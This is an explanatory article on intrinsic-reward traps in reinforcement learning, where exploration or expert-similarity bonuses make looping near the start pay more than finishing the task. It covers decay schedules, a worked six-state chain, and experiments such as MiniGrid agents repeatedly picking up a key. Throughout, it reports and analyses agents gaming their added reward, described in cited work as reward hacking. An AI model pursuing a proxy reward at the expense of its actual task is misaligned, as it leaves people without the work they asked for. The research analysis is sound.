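# Intrinsic-reward traps in reinforcement learning and the decay schedules meant to prevent them

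## Intrinsic rewards and the terms this subject uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and in many tasks it arrives so rarely that trial and error fails. Researchers therefore often add a second, intrinsic reward for exploring or for going where an expert went. If the program can collect this reward near its starting point indefinitely, it can earn more by circling there than by finishing the task. This is called an intrinsic-reward trap. The common remedy is to shrink the added reward, using one of several schedules with different drawbacks.

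### Agent, return and value

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze or a screen of a video game, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are separate attempts that each start afresh, like plays of a game. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

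Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, and the reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the current state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. For example, if a robot's speed affects where it ends up, the state must include its speed as well as its position. The same restriction applies to rewards, so an action in a given state should earn the same reward the thousandth time as the first. A shrinking bonus breaks this rule, which can make learning unstable.

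The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ the reward for the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more.

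In a simple example, three rooms, A, B and C, lie in a row. The agent starts in A and at each step either stays where it is or moves one room to the right. Entering C gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight to C receives the 10 on its second step, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it first waits a step in A, the return drops to 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Under the policy of going straight to C, A has a value of 9 and B a value of 10. If the policy is instead to stay in A or move on with equal probability at each step, the value of A is about 8.2, which is the average return over all possible waiting times.

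The discount factor γ also determines the value of an endless stream of small rewards. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An agent that looks far ahead therefore places a high value on a small reward that never stops.

### Why researchers add a reward

An agent can learn only from rewards it has received. The simplest exploration methods make the agent act at random some of the time, and in the three rooms a few random moves will reach C. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Never Give Up* that the number of steps such methods need grows exponentially with the size of the state space. These methods can do very well where rewards are dense but fail completely where they are sparse.

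*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in a maze built on the video game Doom, where the only reward was +1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a standard learning algorithm ended with an average score of 0%, and the same algorithm with a curiosity bonus ended with 100%. From 350 steps away, the standard algorithm still never succeeded, while the one with the bonus reached a perfect score in 66% of its runs (a rough figure, since the plots rest on three runs of each algorithm). When random noise replaced the curiosity signal, none of the agents found the vest. So to help, an extra reward has to carry some information about where the agent has and has not been.

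The reward that the environment gives for the task itself is the extrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward, or bonus, is one that the agent or its designer computes and adds on top:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

Badia and colleagues use this form, where the weight β sets how much the bonus counts. The letter varies by paper. For example, *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) uses α, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses λ.

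Agents usually train on the total reward, while researchers judge them on the extrinsic part alone, as Badia and colleagues note. The trap depends on that difference. If room A gives an intrinsic reward of 1 on every step that ends there, and there is no time limit, staying in A forever has a return of 10β, against 9 for walking to C. Walking is better at β = 0.5, by 9 to 5, but staying is better at β = 1, by 10 to 9. The agent that stays scores zero on the task even though it has maximised the return it trained on.

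### Three sources of intrinsic reward

The oldest of the common bonuses is based on visit counts. It is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, or taken a given action in that state. With a constant of 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The formula goes back to Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. It uses the square root because statistical uncertainty about a quantity also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as observations accumulate. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus which falls as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent explores too little.

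Plain counts are of no use in large environments, where almost every state is new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts. They train a model that assigns a probability to each state and measure how much that probability rises after one more sighting. If it rises from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A rise from 0.10 to 0.11 gives a pseudo-count of 8.9, as though the agent had visited the state about nine times. A state can also have a positive pseudo-count because it resembles others the agent has visited. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero, an agent given a bonus based on pseudo-counts got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

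Prediction error is another source of intrinsic reward. An agent tends to predict badly in places it does not know, so the size of its error can serve as a measure of novelty. The curiosity bonus in the Doom maze was of this type. It comes from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of Pathak and colleagues, which combines two predictors. The first predicts which action led from one state to the next. This requires only the features of the scene that bear on the agent's actions, so the predictor learns to represent states by those features. The second predicts the next state's features from the current features and the action, and the bonus is proportional to the squared error of that prediction. Using features instead of raw pixels is meant to exclude distractions such as leaves moving in a breeze, which a pixel predictor would keep getting wrong indefinitely.

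Random network distillation (RND) is simpler. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use a neural network with random weights that they never train. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on the states the agent meets, and its squared error is the bonus. The first network's output is arbitrary, but the second copies it well on states like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliar states earn a larger bonus. With this bonus and no reward from the game, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

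The remaining source of intrinsic reward is similarity to an expert. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) uses expert recordings that contain only every fifth state and no actions. It trains autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then try to rebuild it, on these recordings. They rebuild expert-like states accurately and others poorly, so a low error indicates a state the expert might have visited. The bonus is at its maximum when the error is below a lower threshold, zero when it is above an upper one, and falls exponentially in between, sometimes steeply. In the paper's settings for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, a state whose error is a tenth of the way from the lower threshold to the upper one earns about 14% of the full bonus.

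### Fading bonuses and fixed ones

Count bonuses fade by definition as the agent revisits states, and prediction errors tend to fade as the predictor learns. Yuan treats this as a weakness of both families, because an agent is no longer rewarded for exploring once its bonus is gone. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead holds that an intrinsic reward should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

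The bonus does not always fade, however. The standard counterexample is a television showing white noise, which an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next image can watch indefinitely because the noise never becomes predictable. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a precise version, in which an agent chooses once between learning whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a display that shows random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it can learn nothing from watching it. Under a reward for surprise, every optimal policy keeps the display and gives up the information about the alarm, whatever the discount factor. RND avoids this problem because its random network always gives the same output for the same input. But irrelevant details that keep changing are difficult for both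 RND and counting. Badia and colleagues built a maze whose walls change colour at every step, so the agent is unlikely to see the same state twice and states have little chance to become familiar.

The expert-likeness bonus does not fade, even in principle. Malomgré and Simoens finish training the autoencoders beforehand, and a state's bonus depends only on how well the autoencoders rebuild that state. The program can therefore compute the bonus once per state and store it with the rest of the agent's recorded experience.

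In the three-room example, the agent loses 0.9 for each step it waits in A, the difference between 9 and 8.1. A fixed bonus of 1 outweighs that loss every time, so the best policy never leaves. If the bonus is instead 1/√N, the first visit earns 1, which is worth the wait, but the second earns only 0.71, so the best policy moves on. Tripling the weight to β = 3 only postpones the departure until after the eleventh visit. With a fading bonus, the agent may linger, but its incentive to stay shrinks with experience. A fixed reward on a state is the purest case of the trap because it depends on neither surprise nor visit count, so experience never reduces it. Malomgré and Simoens illustrate the danger of their own bonus with a row of six states, in which looping near the start can yield more reward than walking to the task reward at the far end.

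### Three kinds of decay, and the word "global"

Malomgré and Simoens list three ways a designer can make a bonus fade if it does not fade by itself. Global decay lowers β for all states together as training goes on. Lifetime decay lowers a single state's bonus as the agent's visits to it add up over the whole of training. Episodic decay lowers a single state's bonus as visits add up within the current episode, and restores it when the next episode begins. The strictest episodic scheme is the first-visit bonus, which is given only the first time the agent visits a state in each episode.

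The names are confusing because much of the literature uses "global" for something else. Henaff and colleagues call a bonus global if it measures novelty against all of the agent's experience, across every episode. Their example is 1/√N, with N counted over the whole of training, which is lifetime decay. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) still contrasts "global" with "episodic" bonuses in this way. Henaff and colleagues also report that a global bonus based on the agent's position fails if every episode brings a new map. This finding is evidence about counts that carry over from one map to the next, not about lowering β.

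"Lifetime" is the safer word for a bonus of this kind, and it leaves "global" for changes that affect every state at once. It is also close to terms already in use. Badia and colleagues use "life-long" and "inter-episodic" novelty as synonyms, and the survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts "inter-episode" novelty with "intra-episode", or episodic, novelty.

"Episodic" also has a second meaning. Burda and colleagues call the intrinsic return episodic if the sum of future bonuses stops when the game ends, and non-episodic if it continues into the next game. Their agents explored more rooms when it continued. This choice determines how far ahead the agent adds up its bonuses, but not how the bonus for a state shrinks. The RND bonus in those experiments fades over the agent's lifetime in either case.

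## The six-state chain in which looping near the start pays best

Malomgré and Simoens give an example with six states in a row, S1 to S6, where the agent can move one step right or left. The states near the start carry a bonus, the next two carry nothing, and the last state gives the task reward and ends the episode.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
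| Extrinsic reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Expert recordings with a gap in the middle could produce this pattern, since the agent would get no guidance between S3 and S6. Malomgré and Simoens do not calculate what looping and leaving are worth, and they leave open a few details needed to do so. The simplest assumptions are that the agent starts in S1, that it earns a state's reward each time it enters that state, that moving left in S1 keeps it there (and earns the 1 again), and that the weight β is 1.

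The paper is also inconsistent about which states have a bonus. Its text names S1, S2 and S6, while its table adds S3. This discrepancy doesn't change how much better or worse looping does.

### What looping and leaving are worth

The agent makes its decisive choice in S3, at the edge of the gap, where it can step back to S2, return to S3 and repeat this forever. Every step then earns 1, so the return is 1/(1 − γ).

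If the agent leaves instead, the moves into S4 and S5 earn nothing and the move into S6 earns 10 + 1 = 11. The move into S6 is the third, so its reward is discounted by γ² and the return from leaving is 11γ².

With γ = 0.99, the value Malomgré and Simoens use in their experiments with simulated robots, looping is worth 100 and leaving is worth 10.78. An agent that maximises its return will therefore never go to S6. The extrinsic reward there would have to be just over 101, instead of 10, for leaving to be better. Even in S5, one step from the goal, the agent can earn only 11 on its next move, while walking back to S3 and looping is worth 99.

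Even if S3 has no bonus, the agent can step back to S2 and then move between S1 and S2, earning 1 on every step, so from S3 looping is still worth 100 and leaving 10.78. It also matters little whether the agent earns the reward of the state it enters or the state it is in. In the second case, leaving would be worth 11.67 instead of 10.78.

Looping for a while and then leaving is no better. After n steps of looping, the total return is

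(1 − γⁿ) × 1/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × 11γ²

The value of looping for a while and then leaving is a weighted average of the value of looping forever and the value of leaving at once, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. At γ = 0.99, looping longer is always better, so the best choice is never to leave.

The result depends on the discount factor, and in an unexpected way:

| Discount factor γ | Looping forever | Leaving S3 at once | Better choice |
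|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.99 | looping |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.75 | leaving |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 7.04 | leaving |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 8.91 | looping |
| 0.99 | 100.00 | 10.78 | looping |
| 0.999 | 1,000.00 | 10.98 | looping |

Leaving the loop is better only when 11γ²(1 − γ) is greater than 1, which is true for γ between about 0.384 and 0.884. Below that range, the agent discounts the reward of 11 so heavily that the immediate bonuses are worth more. Above it, future bonuses are discounted so little that their sum exceeds the discounted value of the 11. As γ approaches 1, the value of leaving approaches 11, while the value of looping grows without limit. Designers often raise γ to make an agent work towards distant rewards, but raising it above 0.884 here makes the agent keep looping. Without the bonus, the agent would walk to S6 at any γ above zero, because the chain has no other reward.

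The trap also depends on S6 ending the episode. The agent earns 11 once for entering S6 and forfeits all later bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes the same problem with reward functions that language models write: in tasks that end, bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. If the agent instead went back to S1 after reaching S6 and its return kept adding up, walking straight to S6 would earn 13 every five steps, or 2.6 per step against 1 for looping. At γ = 0.99, the walk would be worth about 256 against 100. Letting only the intrinsic return continue into the next episode, as Burda and colleagues do, would not be enough. The straight walk collects three bonuses in five steps while the loop collects five, so the walk would be worth about 70, still less than the loop's 100.

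Malomgré and Simoens point out that the trap is weaker when the state includes the agent's velocity. An agent that earns its bonus by resembling the expert then has to match the expert's speed, which gives it a reason to keep moving through the environment.

### How large the bonus has to be

A simple rule gives the size of bonus that makes looping pay. Suppose that leaving now is worth V, and that the agent can instead wait one step, earn a bonus b and then leave. Waiting reduces the value of leaving from V to γV, so it costs (1 − γ)V. The agent does better to stay as long as

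b > (1 − γ)V

In the three-room example, this loss was 0.9 per step. In the chain with γ = 0.99, it is 0.01 × 10.78 = 0.108, so the bonus of 1 is about nine times as large as it needs to be. A trip from S3 to S2 and back takes two steps, which multiplies both the gain and the loss by 1 + γ, so the threshold is still 0.108.

This figure applies if the bonuses near the start shrink while the one in S6 stays at 1. Lowering β also shrinks the bonus in S6, so leaving is worth (10 + β)γ², and looping becomes worse than leaving once β falls below 0.099. If the bonus can only fall, the agent should leave as soon as it drops below the threshold. If the bonus could rise again later, waiting might be better even below the threshold.

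The threshold also falls as the goal gets further away, because V falls too. In the Doom maze, one set of agents started 270 steps from a vest worth 1. At γ = 0.99, walking straight there is worth about 0.067, so a permanent bonus of 0.0007 per step would make standing still worth more. Researchers add bonuses mainly in tasks like this one, where rewards are rare and distant, but in these tasks a smaller permanent bonus is enough to trap an agent.

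Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a closely related condition for a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal worth 1. Their bonus is β/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its current position in the episode. Stalling for t steps, for example by turning left and right on the spot, pays if

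1 − γᵗ < β × (1/(n + 1) + γ/(n + 2) + … + γᵗ⁻¹/(n + t))

The left side is the return lost by reaching the goal t steps later, and the right side is the bonus earned in the meantime. For a single step, this reduces to 1 − γ < β/(n + 1), which is the rule above with V = 1. Forbes and colleagues tested γ = 0.995 and β = 0.025 as a case in which the bonus often changes the best policy. With these values, a step of delay loses 0.005. The bonus is 0.0125 on the second visit and 0.00625 on the fourth, so stalling increases the return plus bonus until the fifth visit, when the two sides are equal. They tested γ = 0.99 and β = 0.005 as a case in which the bonus seldom changes the best policy. Here a step of delay loses 0.01 and earns at most 0.0025, so stalling never increases the total.

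A loop can compete with the task even if most of its steps earn no reward. If a round takes L steps and earns c in total, repeating it forever is worth at most c/(1 − γᴸ). *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this formula for an agent that earns a bonus whenever it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around, and earns at most 0.118 per round. At γ = 0.99 that adds up to about 2.0, of the same order as the return for reaching the goal.

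### Episodes with a time limit

Many tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, T, and researchers often measure performance by the undiscounted sum of rewards. In the chain, the agent needs five steps to get from S1 to S6. Going straight there earns 1 in S2, 1 in S3 and 11 in S6, a total of 13. Looping for the whole episode earns T, which is more than going straight earns whenever T is greater than 13.

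The best plan combines looping with going straight. The agent loops until it is in S3 with exactly three steps left, then walks to S6. The first T − 3 steps earn 1 each and the last three earn 11 together, for a total of T + 8. In a 100-step episode, this plan earns 108 and completes the task, but only after the agent spends 97 steps collecting bonuses. Going straight earns 13, and looping throughout earns 100.

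It can do so only if its policy depends on the time remaining. In S3, going left is best when 50 steps remain and going right is best when three remain, but a policy based on the state alone cannot distinguish these cases. Leaving at random moments does not solve the problem, because an agent that leaves S3 with R steps remaining gives up R bonuses in exchange for 11, so it gains only if R is between 3 and 10. In a long episode, it will usually leave too early. In practice, an agent without a clock therefore has to choose between 13 and T.

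*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) isolates this difficulty in a task with only two states. The agent can stay in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1, but once there it loses 1 on every further step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent can learn to do this if it knows how much time remains. Otherwise, its best available policy is never to jump. The paper recommends adding the remaining time to the agent's input whenever the time limit is a real part of the task. In the chain, this would allow the agent to reach S6 but would not shorten the looping beforehand.

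If the task has no deadline and the time limit exists only to restart the agent often during training, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the agent treat the cut-off as an interruption and add the estimated value of the state it has reached. Looping then keeps its full value of 1/(1 − γ). If the agent instead treats the cut-off as the end of the task, looping is worth less, but at γ = 0.99 it is still worth more than leaving S3 whenever at least 12 steps remain.

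### Preferring the loop and never finding the goal

An agent may keep looping because it has learned the value of S6 and still values the loop more, or because it has never entered S6 and the loop is the best option it has found. At γ = 0.8, leaving is worth 7.04 and looping only 5, so a well-trained agent can stay in the loop only if it hasn't learned the value of S6. Until it enters S6, all it can learn about the right-hand side of the chain is that S4 and S5 earn nothing.

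How long the agent takes to reach S6 depends on how it explores. A common method, ε-greedy, chooses at random among all the actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. According to *Success Probability of Exploration* (Zhang, Tang and Yao, 2016), practitioners usually start with the textbook setting of ε = 0.1. With two actions, half of the random choices match the preferred action, so the agent goes against its preference on 5% of steps. To get directly from S3 to S6, it must do so three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. An agent looping between S2 and S3 gets one such chance about every two steps, so it needs about 16,000 steps on average to reach S6. If it has instead settled on pushing against the left end of the chain, which earns just as much, it must move to the right five times in a row against its preference,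 which has a probability of 1 in 3.2 million.

By contrast, an agent that moves left or right with equal probability gets from S1 to S6 in 30 steps on average. Without the bonus, an ε-greedy agent that breaks ties at random would move this way until it first reached S6, since it would have no reason to prefer either direction. So the bonus, which is supposed to help the agent explore, makes it take more than 500 times as long to find the goal.

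The delay grows quickly with the length of the gap, because each extra state without a reward makes a direct crossing 20 times less likely. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) attributes the poor scaling of random exploration to the fact that it ignores how much the agent already knows about an action, so the agent keeps retrying actions it knows to be inferior. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of this on chains where the agent can follow a familiar strategy with a small reward or try an unknown, better one. For a chain of N states, the paper gives a lower bound of 99 + 2ᴺ⁻¹¹ episodes for any method that does not plan its exploration over several steps, which is about a million episodes at 31 states. The paper's own method trains several value estimates in parallel and follows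 one for a whole episode, so the agent can persist in one direction. It was the only method tested whose learning time grew gradually with chain length.

Better exploration of this kind would help an agent that has not found S6, but it cannot change the preference for the loop. At γ = 0.99, an agent that explored perfectly would enter S6, learn that leaving S3 is worth 10.78, and go back to looping. Only a change to the rewards or the discount factor would make leaving the better choice. Malomgré and Simoens therefore include shrinking the bonus, by one of the three kinds of decay, in their list of remedies.

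In trained agents, the two failures can be hard to separate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with their distance bonus on two small grid tasks, ten runs each, and none of the 20 runs learned to reach the goal. When the trained agents always took the action they rated highest, they looped in almost every episode. On the easier task, which required finding an opening in a wall, the same algorithm without the bonus learned to reach the goal in every final test episode. This shows that the goal was not hard to find and suggests that the agents preferred the loop. However, an agent that starts looping early in training also visits the goal less often, so preference for the loop and ignorance of the goal can reinforce each other.

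### The argument that a state-only bonus is harmless

Malomgré and Simoens also argue, in the appendix that presents the chain, that a bonus cannot make looping the best policy. They claim that an intrinsic reward that depends only on the state does not change which policies are optimal. If that were true, an agent in the chain could get stuck only because it had not found S6.

The argument starts from the fact that the total value of a policy is the sum of its extrinsic and intrinsic values. For two policies π₁ and π₂, it follows that

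V_total(π₁) − V_total(π₂) = [V_ext(π₁) − V_ext(π₂)] + [V_int(π₁) − V_int(π₂)]

This equation is correct, but Malomgré and Simoens present it as showing that two policies differ by the same amount under the total reward as under the extrinsic reward alone. That would require the last bracket to be zero. They argue that the bonus does not depend on actions, so adding it should not affect how policies rank.

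This step is wrong. The bonus for a given state does not depend on the action the agent takes there, but the agent's actions determine which states it enters next, and so which bonuses it collects. Malomgré and Simoens themselves write that the intrinsic value depends on how often the policy visits each state. In the chain, two policies starting from S3 at γ = 0.99 give these values:

| Policy | Extrinsic value | Intrinsic value | Total value |
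|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving for S6 | 9.80 | 0.98 | 10.78 |
| Looping forever | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Leaving yields 9.80 more extrinsic reward than looping, but looping yields 89.22 more total reward once the bonus is added. The bonus reverses the order of the two policies, so the chain is a counterexample to the claim in the same appendix.

The argument would work if every policy had the same intrinsic value. For example, in a task that never ends, a constant bonus c in every state adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. But if the task can end, even a constant bonus gives the agent a reason to delay the ending.

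Malomgré and Simoens attribute their result to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The theorem in that paper concerns potential-based shaping, in which the added reward is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Although the potential depends only on the state, a bonus that depends only on the state does not usually have this form. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may lead to suboptimal policies. Some such rewards are still harmless. At γ = 0.8, the bonus in the chain does no harm because leaving is still the best choice. Whether a bonus is harmless depends on its size, the discount factor and the distance to the goal, and a designer who has not yet solved the task may be unable to check this in advance.

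In the main text, Malomgré and Simoens make a weaker claim, that the optimal solution stays the same if the intrinsic reward decays to zero. This is true of the end of training, because once β is zero, the total reward is the extrinsic reward and the original optimal policies are optimal again. In the chain at γ = 0.99, going to S6 becomes the best choice earlier, once β is below 0.099. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), a method by Behboudian and colleagues, relies on the same fact and gradually lowers the weight of an added reward to zero. Forbes and colleagues point out that this preserves the optimal policy only by removing the added reward altogether for part of the training, so the designer has to balance its benefits against its drawbacks. After the bonus is removed, an agent that has looped since the start of training without entering S6 still has to find the task reward.

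## Signs of the same failure in trained agents

The chain shows that a bonus can make looping the best policy, but not how often trained agents end up looping. Finding that out requires testing whether an agent keeps collecting its bonus in familiar places and whether it misses a larger task reward by doing so, and few experiments measure both. The clearest cases come from small grid worlds. The evidence from simulated robots, for which Malomgré and Simoens designed their bonus, is less direct.

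### The expert-similarity bonus on simulated robots

Malomgré and Simoens use several autoencoders at once. Each one rebuilds the current state, and another network decides how much each version counts in a weighted sum. The difference between this sum and the true state is the reconstruction loss L. Between the two thresholds, L_min and L_max, the bonus is

κ × e^(−sx), where x = (L − L_min)/(L_max − L_min)

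The exponential lies between 0 and 1, κ sets the size of the bonus, and s sets how steeply it falls. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, κ is 1, and s is 200 for agents that train on the bonus alone. The bonus therefore falls to half its value by the time the loss reaches 0.103, so a state gets either almost all of the bonus or almost none. This makes gaps like the one in the chain more likely.

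The experiments cover five locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with five training runs per method. The autoencoders learn from one expert recording for Swimmer, four for Hopper and ten for each of the other tasks. Before the main training, most agents with a bonus also practise from states taken from the recordings. The average task returns at the end, with near-optimal experts, were:

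| Task | Task reward only | Bonus only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 101 | 321 | 330 |
| Hopper | 2,946 | 2,994 | 3,643 |
| Walker2d | 4,201 | 4,841 | 4,776 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,217 | −326 | 9,867 |
| Ant | 3,604 | 4,612 | 5,282 |

Adding the bonus to the task reward helped in every task except HalfCheetah. Malomgré and Simoens explain that their model recognised expert-like states near the start of HalfCheetah but gave little guidance beyond them, so the agent stayed close to the start. They say lowering L_max could remove the bonus from some of these early states but would widen the gap to the next expert-like region. HalfCheetah's state includes speed, which ought to weaken the trap, but a recorded run presumably begins from a standstill, so an agent could match its opening states without leaving the start.

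This explanation fits the agents trained on the bonus alone, but those agents had no task reward to forgo. The agents trained on both rewards scored only 12% less than those trained on the task reward alone, so they clearly ran. Over a 1,000-step episode, a good runner earns about 11 per step from the task, while the bonus is at most 1 per step, so standing still could not have been the better policy. The paper gives no figures for where the agents spent their time.

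A second version of HalfCheetah rewards the agent only for reaching checkpoints. The bonus-only agents used the same thresholds, steepness and scale as before, but this time they did best, averaging 263, compared with 128 for agents with both rewards and 89 for agents with the checkpoint reward alone. The results varied widely between runs, but the same bonus settings evidently do not always keep an agent at the start.

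Malomgré and Simoens also varied the threshold L_min on Ant, a four-legged robot, again training agents on the bonus alone. At 0.006, the average task return was 4,139 and the intrinsic return was 920. At the loosest setting, the task return fell to −1,813, but the intrinsic return was still 917, close to the maximum of 1,000. (This setting is 0.3 in the paper's text but 0.03 in its tables.) A loose threshold counts many poor states as expert-like, so a nearly perfect intrinsic return can accompany very bad behaviour. Because training did not include the task reward, the test doesn't show that agents would pursue the bonus over a task reward they were also given.

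Researchers had described the same danger earlier in imitation learning, where a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward the harder they are to tell apart. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that if this reward is never negative, the agent has a reason to loop near the expert's states without finishing. In their example, the expert walks from one state to a second and then to the goal. At γ = 0.99, going back once before finishing increases the agent's total discounted reward unless the reward for the first step is below about 2% of the reward for the last one. With a fully trained discriminator, the first reward would be about 63% of the last.

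In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) considered an agent that follows the expert until just before the goal and then alternates between a wrong action and a right one. If only right actions earn a reward, alternating earns more than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618. They also trained agents on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, where agents with always-positive rewards did not complete the tasks. That experiment used three runs per setting, and the agents again had no separate task reward.

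### Picking up the same key 297 times

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) comes closest to reproducing the chain with trained agents. In the MiniGrid task DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of at most 1. One group of agents also earned a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door movement, however often they repeated it. In all 20 runs, these agents repeated the actions for the bonus instead of learning the task, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. The agent has to drop the key before picking it up again, so the pick-ups and drops fill nearly the whole 640-step episode.

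The intrinsic return was 77 per episode, or about 0.12 per step. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of that size is worth about 12, far more than the goal, so the agents had found the better policy under their total reward. In an earlier round of experiments, agents that could earn each bonus only once per episode solved the task in all 20 runs, which suggests that the repeated bonuses were the problem. But agents trained with the same settings as the key collectors and no bonus also failed in all 20 runs. The fixed bonus changed how the agents failed, and removing it would not have been enough to solve the task.

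Metoyer also tested a bonus that cannot make endless repetition worthwhile. It rewards the agent for relieving simulated needs that grow over time, up to a total of 0.75 per episode. When the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 runs on DoorKey still ended with the agent repeatedly picking up the key. At the fastest growth rate, agents that did this had an average return of −0.94, including the task reward, while a path to the goal earned at least 0.97 on each of 200 maps. Not knowing about the goal does not seem to explain this either. When agents started in the goal room early in training, about as many runs had repeated pick-ups, at 10 of 20 against 9 of 20.

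So agents can loop even when looping earns less than reaching the goal. Malegaonkar and colleagues found something similar with a tiny reward for re-entering known squares of a maze. Collected forever, the reward was worth only about 0.16, against 1 for the goal, yet it cut the success rate of agents with a memory from 14–20% to 2–7%. The designers set this reward by hand, so the result is not evidence about novelty bonuses. But it does show that keeping a bonus below the threshold calculated for the chain may not be enough to protect a learning agent.

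The failure also depends on the task. In KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid task, Metoyer's agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training but later stopped, and all 80 runs with the needs-based reward solved the task.

### How bonuses change the behaviour of game-playing agents

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (*Minding Motivation*, 2025) looked for changes in behaviour more systematically. They compared agents that had no bonus with agents that had one of three bonuses: a count bonus of 1/√N, the curiosity bonus ICM, or "max entropy", which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of action random. They also combined each bonus with Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), a correction meant to leave the optimal policies unchanged. They ran each method ten times on each of five MiniGrid maps.

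Besides task return, they recorded the share of squares each agent visited and drew heatmaps of where it spent its time. They also calculated each agent's "policy divergence" from the agent without a bonus by letting both act for 5,000 steps, adding up the absolute differences in how often the two agents stood on each square, and dividing by 5,000. A value of 0 means that the agents spent their time identically, and 2 means that they had no square in common. Half the value is the share of time they spent in different places.

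| Map | Count | Max entropy | ICM | Count + GRM | Max entropy + GRM | ICM + GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Empty | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The bonuses changed behaviour considerably. On FourRooms, the max-entropy agents spent 42% of their time in different places from the agents without a bonus. Two agents trained without a bonus would also differ somewhat, but Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report by how much. They judged that the bonuses mostly brought policies closer to the best one. On RedBlueDoors, agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, while those with count or ICM bonuses learned the task in all ten.

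The FourRooms map looks most like the trap. The goal and the starting position change between episodes, and the agent usually has to search more than one room. Max-entropy agents stayed mainly in the first room early in training, and later they still searched too much within rooms. ICM agents spent much of their time in the first room and those next to it, and seldom found the goal, but Count agents left the first room early. All three bonuses lowered the average task return. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the agent pursues the added reward at the expense of the task.

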